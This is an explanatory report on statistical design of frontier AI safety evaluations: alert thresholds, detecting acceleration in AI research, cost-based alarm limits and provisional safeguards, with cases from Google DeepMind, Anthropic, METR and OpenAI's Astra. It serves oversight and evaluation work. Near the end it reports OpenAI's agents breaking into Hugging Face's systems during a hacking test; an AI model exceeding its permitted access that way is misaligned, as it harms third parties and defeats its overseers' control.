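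The cyber tests for Gemini 3 Pro come close to that last situation. The model solved nearly all of the older hard challenges and none of the new ones, so neither set could measure small gains in between. Challenges of intermediate length, or credit for each completed stage, would measure those gains.

The model also gives the minimum buffer between the alert and the critical level. To keep the chance of reaching the critical level without an alarm at or below α, the buffer must be at least ln(1/α)/k. With α at 5%, that is 1.5 units for the sensitive tests and 6 for the weak ones. If the critical level were 5, the weak tests' alert would fall below the bottom of the scale, so an early alert can't make up for the tests' weakness.

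Bova and colleagues simulated what happens when competition cuts spending on new tests. The estimates improve at first, because the early tests still cover the abilities that systems are gaining. Then systems outgrow the tests, and the bias in the estimates grows quickly just past the threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near today's abilities and tests near a distant threshold. Funding only the first lets the bias build up, and funding only the second hides systems' progress towards the threshold.

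They also sketch six situations that a cautious government might face. When danger is rising slowly and is far from any threshold, they suggest adding tests near the threshold and writing down beforehand which results would show that current estimates are too low. If new tests suddenly show danger growing much faster, they suggest more testing, because the growth may really have sped up or earlier tests may have underestimated the danger for years. If systems have repeatedly proved more dangerous than first thought, and a stronger one is about to appear near the threshold, they suggest requiring smaller steps between systems to gain time.

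Two other cases involve a lack of good tests. New abilities seem safe after little testing in one, and danger seems to level off as funding for tests falls in the other. The advice for both is to invest in tests before trusting the trend. In the last case, AI has already transformed the economy while testing has deteriorated. The advice there is to assume that systems may have passed the thresholds and to keep them out of critical infrastructure until developers can make a strong case for their safety.

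These results depend on strong assumptions, which Bova and colleagues say are unlikely to hold in practice. Real dangers don't fit on a single scale, and nobody knows the sensitivity of an actual set of tests, so the numbers are only illustrations. The most important limitation for setting an alarm is that the model has no false positives. Greater sensitivity is therefore always better in the model, and it can't help a company decide how many false alarms to accept.

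False positives would matter a great deal here. The estimate is the highest level found, so one false positive among many tests is enough to raise it too far. In the model, results also persist from one round to the next, so the error would be permanent. A real programme needs a way to withdraw an alarm.

### When an alarm moves its own threshold

If a model has reached an alert threshold but its risks remain acceptable and its abilities remain far from the critical level, Google DeepMind's response plan "may include updating the alert threshold" to keep the buffer appropriate. In practice, this would mean raising the threshold.

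Allowing this makes sense because the cyber alert had been on since Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it could not signal that Gemini 3 Pro had solved nearly twice as many hard challenges.

Raising the alert threshold is proper recalibration only if new evidence has changed a term in the buffer. Suppose the system in the earlier example scores 36%, above the alert threshold of 31.4%. Staff spend a month improving the scaffold and prompts, then test the system on 800 fresh tasks, where it scores 39%. Their work on elicitation justifies cutting the remaining elicitation allowance from ten points to five, and the larger test reduces the error allowance to 3.5 points. With the growth allowance still at 12 points, the new alert threshold is 39.5% for scores measured in the new way. The system is now below the threshold by only half a point, so almost any further growth will trigger the alert again.

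Suppose the staff keep the old probe but raise the alert threshold to 45% because experts feel that 60% is a long way off. A system scoring just under 45% might have a true rate of 51.5%. Ten more points from better elicitation would put it past the critical level of 60% without any growth in the system's capability, and the staff would have had no alert beforehand.

The weapons alert is harder to judge. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached it, and Google DeepMind at first could not rule out that the model had also reached the critical level, though later analysis found that it had not. The company then revised its framework to focus on the additional real-world harm a model would cause, and Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert under the new rules. The rule change, rather than a weaker model, seems to explain this, since Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than earlier models on LAB-Bench, a set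 of biology research questions, and about the same on a virology troubleshooting test.

The new rule may well be better. Correct answers to biology questions don't reliably show what a novice can do in a laboratory, and experts who tried to get dangerous help from Gemini 3 Pro mostly found that it saved time. Google DeepMind also kept its safeguards for weapons risks, which limits the damage if the new threshold is too high. But outsiders can't separate the effect of the rule from that of the model. Applying both rules to both models would have made this possible, just as a bridging design separates the effect of a scaffold from that of a model.

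Even honest recalibration tends to raise thresholds. A threshold that is too low causes an alarm, so somebody investigates and corrects it, while one that is too high causes no alarm and goes unexamined. Suppose half of all thresholds start five points too low and half five points too high. Correcting only the ones that cause alarms leaves thresholds 2.5 points too high on average. Google DeepMind can also lower thresholds when fast progress makes the buffer inadequate, but that too is at its discretion. Reviewing every threshold on a schedule, whether or not it has caused an alarm, would remove the imbalance.

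Repeated analysis creates a similar problem. If a follow-up test has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, there is a 49% chance that at least one of three independent follow-ups will clear it. A company that stops at the first reassuring result will therefore often clear a dangerous model. Bova and colleagues list "motivated reasoning" among the barriers to good testing. They describe staff who, under a tight deadline, dismiss a warning as a false positive and then design new tests to justify the dismissal.

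A company can guard against this by choosing the follow-up test before any alert goes off, and by asking outsiders to approve a higher threshold. The framework provides for outside experts "as needed", but *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, finds that it relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. A simpler protection is to add a second alert instead of moving the first. In the example, an alert at 45% would signal further growth, while the one at 31% would stay on and keep the safeguards in place.

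## Anthropic's test for a change in the rate of progress

Every alert threshold in the last section depended on an estimate of growth, so a developer needs to compare slopes to see whether progress has sped up. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave only to selected partners, introduced such a comparison.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

Because models soon outgrow any single benchmark, Anthropic combines many of them using item response theory, which psychologists developed for comparing students who had answered different exam questions. The method gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, on the same scale. In the version that Anthropic adapted from Epoch AI, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

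1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a is 0.1, models with abilities of 140, 150 and 160 should score 27%, 50% and 73%. Two models can be compared even if they took no benchmark in common, as long as other models link the benchmarks they did take.

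Anthropic built its index, the Anthropic ECI, using about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. It fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 points. The index isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's public index.

The index becomes imprecise near the top. On the benchmark above, a rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.4 points of ability, but a rise from 97% to 98% corresponds to 4.2 points. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its index score had wide error bars.

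Any claim about the rate of progress also depends on how the scale is spaced. A trend that is straight on one scale can be curved on another, even if both scales rank the models identically. For example, if the length of task that models can complete doubles at regular intervals, the trend is straight on a logarithmic scale but curves upward on a linear scale of hours.

### One slope divided by another

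To measure the rate of progress, Anthropic plots the score of each model's best configuration against time and keeps only the models that beat all their predecessors. It then picks a breakpoint, fits a line with one slope before it and another after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. For Mythos Preview, it did this with the breakpoint at each of the three previous models in turn.

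The slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the break at the next model, Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4.

Nine days later, Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7 gave a simpler comparison. A straight line fitted to the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 had a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line and Opus 4.7 was 1.0 above it. At that slope, 5.8 points is 0.43 years of progress, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend and Opus 4.7 was less than one month ahead.

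Five months is a big lead, but it does not by itself explain a ratio as high as 4.3. That comes from the position of the breakpoint. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on February 5 and Mythos Preview on April 7, so a break at Opus 4.6 leaves a single model after it, and the second piece of the line runs straight to that model however uncertain its score is. If b is the old slope, d the new model's height above the old line and τ the time since the breakpoint, the ratio is

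1 + d/(bτ).

For Mythos Preview this gives 1 + 5.8/(13.6 × 2/12), or about 3.6. The same gap gives a very different ratio when the wait is longer or shorter:

| Months from the breakpoint to the new model | Ratio if the model is 1 point above the line | Ratio if it is 5.8 points above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 12 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

Moving the break back to Opus 4.5 spreads the gap over more than four months, and the second piece must then also pass near Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 was on the old line, the ratio falls to about 1.9. One high score on its own would therefore produce roughly the low and high ends of Anthropic's range.

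### How far above the line is unusual

A better first question is whether an unchanged trend could have produced a model 5.8 points above the line. A prediction interval answers this by giving the range in which the next model should fall. For a line through n models, it is

ŷ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²).

Here ŷ is the line's value at the new model's date, x₀. The earlier dates are xᵢ, with average x̄, and s is the typical scatter of the earlier models around the line. The 1 under the root allows for the new model's own scatter, and the other two terms allow for errors in the line's height and slope. The last term grows as the line extends further beyond the data.

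Suppose the eight models came out three months apart and the new one two months after the last. The terms 1 + 0.125 + 0.413 add up to 1.54, and the square root is 1.24. With eight models and two fitted quantities, t is 2.45 for a 95% interval, so the limit is 3.0 times the scatter. If earlier models typically missed the line by one point, Mythos Preview was far outside the interval and Opus 4.7 was well inside it. With typical misses of two points, the limit rises to 6.1 points and even Mythos Preview was inside.

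This calculation assumes that Anthropic measured the new model as precisely as the old ones, which is unlikely because of the lack of hard benchmarks. Anthropic's 95% interval for a later model, Mythos 5, ran from 157.3 to 165.4, which implies a standard error of about two points. Combining an error of that size with a one-point scatter gives a total standard error of about 2.4 points. Mythos Preview was then 2.4 standard errors above the line, which is suggestive but not overwhelming evidence. A gap of only 2.3 points would have been enough for a ratio of two, and a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in six.

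Anthropic's intervals may also be too narrow. Anthropic recalculates the index 100 times, each time using a random 80% of the benchmarks. Because these selections overlap heavily, the results vary only about half as much as they would with an entirely new set of benchmarks of the same size. Doubling the error to correct for this would leave Mythos Preview only 1.3 standard errors above the line. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could raise or lower the model's score.

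### Trying three breakpoints

Testing three breakpoints is a multiple comparison because each one is another chance to find a bend. The three results are strongly related because the newest model affects all of them. With the release dates assumed above and a 5% false-alarm limit for each test, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 9%. Lowering each limit to about 2.6% would reduce this overall chance to 5%.

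A tester who lets the data choose the breakpoint needs a larger correction. The usual statistic for a single breakpoint chosen in advance compares how well one line and two lines fit the data. In *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (1993), Donald Andrews calculated how large the highest value of this statistic is likely to be if the tester tries every permitted breakpoint and nothing has changed. When one coefficient may change and the search covers the middle 70% of the series, the 5% limit rises from 3.84 to nearly 9.

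That search leaves out the ends because a slope fitted to a few points is unstable. In a series of nine models, it would exclude a break at Opus 4.6, which has only one model after it. Andrews's limits are also for long series without a time trend, so simulation is more reliable for a series as short as Anthropic's. The tester generates thousands of sets of nine scores from a straight line with realistic errors, records the highest ratio across the three breakpoints in each set, and raises an alarm only if the real ratio exceeds 95% of the simulated ones.

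Anthropic also recalculated the index at each past release, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break at first. This check matters because Anthropic repeats the test at each release. With a 9% chance of a false bend per test, eight releases would have about a 50% chance of producing at least one if the tests were independent.

### A single jump or a steeper climb

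Even if Mythos Preview was truly above the trend, the rate of progress may not have increased. The trend line could have shifted upwards once and kept its old slope. Results from later models are needed to distinguish a one-time shift from a steeper slope.

Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were on the old trend line. Opus 5 was the first model in Anthropic's middle-sized Opus class to score above it, and Anthropic called the evidence inconclusive. Mythos 5.1 later scored 161.98, about as far above the old line as other recent Mythos models. Anthropic then concluded that Mythos Preview's jump was probably "a one-time event" that raised the whole line.

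The scores alone are weak support for this conclusion. If the slope had nearly doubled, later models would pull away from the old line by about one extra point a month. Each model's score has a standard error of 2.4 points, so it would take about five months for the gap to reach two standard errors, enough for a single new score to separate the two explanations. The interval for Mythos 5.1 also runs from 158.2 to 169.0, which leaves room for several more points of progress. Between the cards for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, new data in the index lowered Mythos 5's score by 1.8 points and Opus 5's by 1.4, so a tester should compare models only within one version of the index.

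METR reached a different conclusion after its staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

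The two conclusions differ less than they seem to, because a single jump also steepens a line fitted across it. Suppose models come out evenly over the twelve months after October 2025, progress keeps its old slope, and one jump of 5.8 points happens in April. A two-piece line with its break in October would then show a ratio of about 1.5. The jump could explain just over half of the acceleration in METR's estimate, but a ratio of 1.9 would also require some faster progress.

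Epoch AI had the same difficulty with an earlier change. It compared several trend shapes for the period from 2023 onwards and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. The best fit gave reasoning models a separate line, with a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep as that of other models. Several other curves also fitted individual measures well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise rate.

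### What counts as double

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4, makes the rate of progress part of a safety threshold for automated research. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. The other way to meet it is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which requires both of the following:

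- Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and also at double the fastest extended rate it has seen without significant help from AI. "Extended" means over at least three generations of models.
- Automated research could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, in a way that would probably lead to still more acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of normal progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain. On Anthropic's index, where the slope is 13.6 points a year, doubling would raise it to about 27 points a year.

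Comparing the new rate with the fastest earlier rate keeps slow periods from lowering the threshold. Suppose progress averaged 13.6 points a year but ran at 16 for three generations. A new rate of 25.8 is 1.9 times the average but only 1.6 times the fastest earlier rate, and the threshold is 32 points a year rather than 27. Excluding periods with significant AI help keeps each acceleration from raising the threshold for the next.

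METR's estimate of 1.9 is so close to two that the result depends on the burden of proof. Read as a rough probability distribution, its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 gives about a 40% chance that the true ratio is two or more. An alarm would go off if the rule were that a doubling can't be ruled out, but not if the rule required proof of one. The policy's wording, "observe or expect", falls somewhere in between. In its cards for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that it has not seen a "sustained" doubling caused by AI. The policy sets a minimum length for the earlier period of progress but none for the doubling itself, so the word "sustained" seems to make the threshold harder to reach.

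### What caused the bend

A slope ratio can't identify the cause of an acceleration. A larger model, more computing power, a new idea from a human researcher and automated research could all steepen the line in the same way. So could a set of benchmarks that happens to suit the new model.

Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the rate of progress. The most direct is that the people behind the advances it could identify said in interviews that they had made them without significant help from AI. Anthropic gave outside reviewers more detail than it published, so the public has to take this largely on trust.

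The second reason is that Mythos Preview could not have sped up its own development, so any help would have come from weaker models. This is a good argument that Mythos Preview didn't cause an acceleration, but it doesn't rule out that those earlier models caused one. It also doesn't address what Anthropic should expect from the models that Mythos Preview helps to build.

The third concerns the step from productivity to progress. In a survey, Anthropic's technical staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive on average as they would be without AI. But research also needs computing power, and Anthropic estimated that doubling the rate of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger. If progress grows as productivity raised to a fixed exponent, those figures imply an exponent of about 0.19, and a fourfold productivity gain speeds up progress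 by only 1.3 times. With an exponent of 0.4, the same gain would speed it up by 1.74 times, and a 5.7-fold gain would double it. The argument therefore depends heavily on the exponent, which nobody has measured well.

The survey is also weak evidence because it was an informal Slack poll that 130 people chose to answer. In its comments on Mythos 5.1, METR suspected that the answers were too high, an error that would favour Anthropic's conclusion. METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, wording and coarse questions.

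Finally, Anthropic followed up several early reports that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. The contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out a human's plan. Because Anthropic checked only the positive claims, it could correct exaggerations but not find contributions that nobody had noticed.

Outsiders offered other explanations. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, attributed the jump to model size, arguing that Opus 4.7's place almost exactly on the line showed how much Anthropic had gained by moving to the larger Mythos class. That comparison works like a bridge between scaffolds because it holds the class of model roughly constant, but Opus 5 later scored above the trend, so size can't be the full explanation. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*,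 raised the possibility that Anthropic's index leans towards agentic coding tasks, which would make a gain concentrated in coding look like a general one.

METR's later figures don't settle the benchmark question either. With models from all developers included, its ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

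METR disagreed with Anthropic more clearly about the cause. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Both views can be partly right, because Anthropic's interviews concerned the advances behind one model, while METR was judging the state of research about six months later. Outsiders can't fully check either account. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

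Under the policy, however, automation need only be a plausible cause. If METR's guess is even roughly right, that condition is met and the remaining dispute is over whether progress has doubled. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In November, Anthropic again decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected to that decision, citing the estimate METR had published only days before.

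## Designing a monthly test programme from the costs of its errors

METR's estimate of 1.9 would set off an alarm under one burden of proof but not another. Before any results come in, a developer can decide how much proof an alarm needs by working out how serious each kind of mistake would be. In a hypothetical programme, a developer tests a deployed model every month on four dangerous abilities, using 100 fresh tasks for each from a large pool. The model initially solves 20% of the tasks for each ability, and the smallest gain of concern is 15 percentage points, to 35%. For simplicity, we assume that the developer knows the baseline exactly and that all errors are independent.

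### Limits for 100 tasks and for 30

An unchanged model's score has a standard deviation of 4 points by the coin-toss formula. A one-sided test at the 5% level sets the limit 1.645 standard deviations above the baseline, at 26.6%. A model that has improved to 35% will exceed this limit about 96% of the time. But the chance of at least one false alarm over the year's 48 tests is again 91%.

A Bonferroni correction sets the false-alarm rate for each test at 0.05/48, or 0.10%. This raises the limit to 3.08 standard deviations above the baseline, or 32.3%, and lowers the chance of a false alarm during the year to about 5%. The test now detects the gain in about 71% of rounds, so detection takes 1.4 rounds on average.

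These figures come from the normal curve, but a real score is a whole number of tasks. The exact chance of solving at least k of n tasks is

P = Σ C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n.

| Tasks | Alarm at | At least one false alarm in 48 tests | Gain caught in one round | Average rounds to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27 | 94% | 96% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 33 | 7% | 70% | 1.4 |
| 100 | 34 | 3.5% | 62% | 1.6 |
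| 30 | 10 | 95% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 30 | 13 | 14% | 22% | 4.5 |
| 30 | 14 | 4% | 13% | 7.9 |

The normal curve slightly underestimates the chance of a false alarm, because at a success rate of 20% very high scores are more common than it predicts. With 100 tasks, a limit of 34 is needed to keep the actual yearly chance below 5%.

With 30 tasks, the corrected limit on the normal curve is 42.5%, well above the improved model's average score of 35%. The alarm therefore goes off only when the model has a lucky round, which takes about five rounds on average. The limit must be a whole number of tasks, so the developer has to choose between 13, which gives a slightly shorter wait but too many false alarms, and 14, which gives an average wait of nearly eight months.

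### From costs to a limit

Neither the 5% level nor the correction for 48 tests takes any account of harm. To include it, let p be the probability, given the evidence, that the ability has really crossed the level of concern. Acting is a mistake only if it has not, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p)C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost of doing nothing is pC_miss. Acting is cheaper when pC_miss is larger than (1 − p)C_false, which means when

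p > C_false/(C_false + C_miss).

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability of a real problem reaches 1/51, or about 2%. Foo and Chang (2026), in *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction*, derive the same rule for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies it to computer security alerts and adds that analysts should escalate very uncertain alerts that fall just below the threshold.

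Using real costs to set a threshold can save a lot of money. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021) works through an example in which inspectors measure a voltage to decide whether a structure needs repair. The total cost is €1.4 million with the limit that minimises expected cost, compared with €1.9 million with a limit that earlier researchers had recommended.

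The p in this rule is not a p-value. A p-value is the chance of such a high score if nothing has changed, while the rule needs the chance of a real gain once the score is known. To get from one to the other, the developer needs a prior, meaning the chance of a gain before seeing the score. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the same ratio as in Wald's test, which for x solved tasks out of 100 is

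1.75ˣ × 0.8125¹⁰⁰⁻ˣ.

This ratio is close to 1 when the model solves 27 tasks, and each additional solved task multiplies it by 2.15. The table gives the lowest score at which the developer should act.

| Prior chance of a gain, per test | A miss costs 5 false alarms | 50 false alarms | 500 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 34 | 31 | 28 |
| 2% | 31 | 28 | 25 |
| 20% | 27 | 24 | 21 |

A prior of 2% means about one real gain a year across the 48 tests. If a miss is also 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the right limit is 28, close to the uncorrected one. The corrected limit of 34 would make sense only if gains were ten times rarer and a miss were only five times as bad as a false alarm. With one gain a year and a miss 50 times as bad, the expected harm from errors each year equals that of about 18 false alarms at a limit of 34, compared with 4.3 at a limit of 28.

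Nobody knows these priors and costs precisely, but a tenfold error in either moves the limit by only about three tasks.

### When a second test is worth its price

The developer can order a further test before deciding whether to act. Foo and Chang show that this is worthwhile when the test should reduce the expected cost of error by more than the test itself costs. Suppose one ability scores 28 on its first 100 tasks, which raises the probability of a real gain from a prior of 2% to 4%. Acting would then have an expected cost of 0.96 false alarms, and doing nothing would cost 2.0. If the developer instead runs 100 more tasks within a few days and applies the cost rule to all 200, the expected cost falls to 0.12. The repeat is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than 0.84 false alarms.

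This suggests a better programme than any in the first table. The developer repeats the test whenever a score reaches 25, adds the two results and acts if the model has solved at least 55 of the 200 tasks. The repeats add about 15% to the year's tasks. The programme detects a gain in 98% of rounds and has a false alarm about once in four years. Its expected yearly cost, apart from the extra tasks, falls from the equivalent of 4.3 false alarms to about 1.2.

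### Shiryaev's method

The cost rule treats each month separately, although several slightly high scores in a row are stronger evidence than one, as a CUSUM recognises. It also treats a miss as final, when the developer will in fact test again next month. Albert Shiryaev dealt with both problems in the early 1960s, according to the history in *Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2013). He assumed that a change has the same probability, ρ, of happening in each round, and looked for the alarm time T that minimises

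P(T < ν) + λE[(T − ν)⁺],

where ν is the time of the change. The first term is the chance of a false alarm. The second is the average delay after the change, multiplied by the cost of one round's delay, λ, measured in false alarms.

Shiryaev proved that the best procedure is to keep updating the probability that the change has already happened, and to raise the alarm when it reaches a fixed level. Each round has two steps:

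1. Add the chance that the change happened since the last round: q = p + (1 − p)ρ.
2. Include the new score, whose likelihood ratio is L: p = qL/(qL + 1 − q).

Suppose ρ is 2% a month in the programme and the scores for one ability are 26, 27 and 28 in successive months, with no repeats. The probability of a gain is 0.9% after the first month, 2.7% after the second and 9.2% after the third. A score of 28 in the first month would have brought it to only 4%.

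The best alarm threshold usually has no simple formula, but it is at most 1/(1 + λ). Waiting another month costs at least λp and an alarm now costs 1 − p, so the developer should never wait once p reaches that limit. If a gain that goes unnoticed for five months costs as much as 50 false alarms, each month costs as much as ten, so λ is 10. The limit is then 1/11, or 9.1%, and the third score sets off the alarm. A tester who wanted at most a 5% chance of a false alarm would wait until p reached 95%, which ignores the cost of waiting.

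Halme and Koivunen compared Shiryaev's procedure with the CUSUM in simulations, with every method set to average 1,000 rounds between false alarms. The CUSUM had the shortest worst-case delay, which occurred when the change came at the start. Shiryaev's procedure was faster when the change came later.

False alarms and delays can also be penalised in other ways. Halme and Koivunen describe a version in which a false alarm carries a smaller penalty the closer it comes to the real change. This would suit safeguards that a developer will soon need anyway. Shiryaev's procedure is also best for this version under some conditions. Vincent Poor studied a penalty for delay that grows by a factor of β each round, and showed that the best response is to add ln β to the CUSUM every round. If the harm from an unnoticed gain doubled every month, this would add 0.69 a month, slightly less than one more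 solved task would add.

### When the developer must rule out a gain

In every test so far, the developer carries on unless the evidence shows a gain. The burden of proof can also run the other way, so that safeguards stay on until the developer shows that no gain of 15 points has occurred. Medical researchers use a test of this kind, called a non-inferiority test, to show that a new drug is not worse than an old one by more than an agreed margin. For a gain in a dangerous ability, the developer clears the model if

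(p̂ − p₀) + z_α × SE < δ,

where p̂ is the new score, p₀ is the baseline, δ is the smallest gain of concern and SE is the standard error of the difference. In words, even the upper confidence limit on the gain has to be below 15 points. If the baseline is exact, SE is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). In a paired comparison it is √(f/N), where f is the flip rate.

With 100 tasks, the formula clears a model that solves 27 or fewer. But a model with a true rate of 35% has an exact 5.6% chance of scoring that low, so the strict limit is 26. An ordinary exact test at the 5% level raises an alarm at 28 or more. The two burdens of proof therefore give different results only for a score of 27.

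The burden of proof matters far more in a small programme. With 30 tasks, the ordinary test raises an alarm at a score of 11 or more, and the reversed test clears the model only at five or fewer. An unchanged model scores between six and ten in 55% of rounds, which is too low to show a gain and too high to rule one out. A developer who saves money by using fewer tasks benefits from this uncertainty under the ordinary test, because no alarm is raised, but is worse off under the reversed test, because the model is not cleared.

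The number of tasks needed for a good chance of clearing an unchanged model is

n = (z_α√(p₁(1 − p₁)) + z_β√(p₀(1 − p₀)))²/δ²,

where p₁ = p₀ + δ. At 5% significance and 80% power, this gives 56 tasks for a margin of 15 points and 440 for a margin of five.

If a model must pass on all four abilities, the chance of wrongly clearing one with a gain in any of them is still at most 5%, even without a correction for multiple tests. But an unchanged model will fail to clear at least one ability in about one month in five. Repeated attempts again increase the risk of wrongly clearing a model. If a single clearance were enough to end the safeguards for good, a model with a real gain in one ability would have about a 35% chance of getting that ability cleared within a year.

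A reversed burden of proof also rewards poor testing, because a weak scaffold lowers the model's score and helps it pass. One remedy is to run the same test on a model known to have the ability. If that model also fails, a low score for the new model doesn't show that it lacks the ability.

OpenAI has moved some way towards reversing the burden of proof. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High, the lower of the two risk levels in its safety policy. Its models' scores on a set of hacking challenges had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. At that rate, about 16 points a month, few safety buffers would last until the next quarterly test. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured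 safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. It described full safety cases, which are complete evidence-based arguments about risk, as a goal the company had not yet reached.

### Matching the response to the evidence

A false alarm that leads to running another 100 tasks costs much less than one that cuts off customers, so each response has its own C_false and its own limit. Suppose provisional safeguards, such as stricter refusals and closer monitoring, cost one unit if unnecessary, restricting access to the model costs ten, and a missed gain still costs 50. Under the cost rule, safeguards are justified once the probability of a gain reaches 1/51, or about 2%, and restricted access once it reaches 10/60, or about 17%.

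| Result for one ability | Probability of a real gain | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 25 or more of 100 | 0.4% or more | Repeat the test on 100 fresh tasks within days |
| 55 to 57 of 200 | 4% to 16% | Add provisional safeguards and spend a few weeks on harder elicitation |
| 58 or more of 200 | 29% or more | Restrict access as well |

A first score of 29 and a repeat of 31 give a probability of 65%, so the developer restricts access. If the repeat is 21 instead, the probability drops below 0.1% and the developer closes the matter. A first score of 34 gives a probability of 81% without a repeat, so the developer should act before repeating the test.

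These probabilities hold only if the two rounds are independent. A batch of easy tasks or a change in the grading software could raise both scores, so somebody should read a sample of the newly solved tasks before the second round. Trying harder to elicit a model's capabilities also changes the measurement, so it needs a bridging design in which the old model is tested with the new elicitation method too.

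### OpenAI's preliminary evidence on Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI had to decide what to do about an upcoming model called Astra on the basis of a few days of tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) places a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. Testing starts with automated tests, for which OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance. An internal committee can then order "deep dives", such as attempts by human experts to draw out the ability.

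On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Without waiting for proof, the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and planned tests with government agencies and outside organisations.

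Further testing continued until September 1, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was at the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on a public benchmark for writing exploits, but OpenAI suspected that the answers had leaked into the model's training data. Staff therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released the model two days after the confirmation, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

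If OpenAI had waited for this confirmation, it would have gone on developing Astra under weaker controls for another 25 days. The provisional alarm was correct, but one correct alarm can't show how many others would be false. The burden it imposed is also hard to isolate. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run. But these measures also followed a separate incident, not involving Astra, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking test. OpenAI estimated that its wider monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that limits on Astra's hacking abilities also block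 some legitimate work by defenders.

Provisional measures can also be milder than those for a confirmed finding. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI paused only some of the work. When it made the formal finding, it also judged its new safeguards sufficient, so the requirement to halt may never have applied.

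### Alarm fatigue

People who receive many false alarms start to ignore the real ones. With a limit of 28 and no repeats, the hypothetical programme produces about 1.6 false alarms and 0.9 correct ones a year, so nearly two alarms in three are false. If staff come to dismiss 30% of alarms without a proper look, the share of gains they catch in the first round falls from 94% to 66%. That is about the same as with the corrected limit, so a low limit is an improvement only if staff keep responding to its alarms.

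The automatic repeat also helps here, because nobody has to look at a first score of 25 and only about one in five alarms that reach staff is false. The developer can also combine simultaneous alarms about several abilities into one and assign it to one person, since the alarms probably share a cause.

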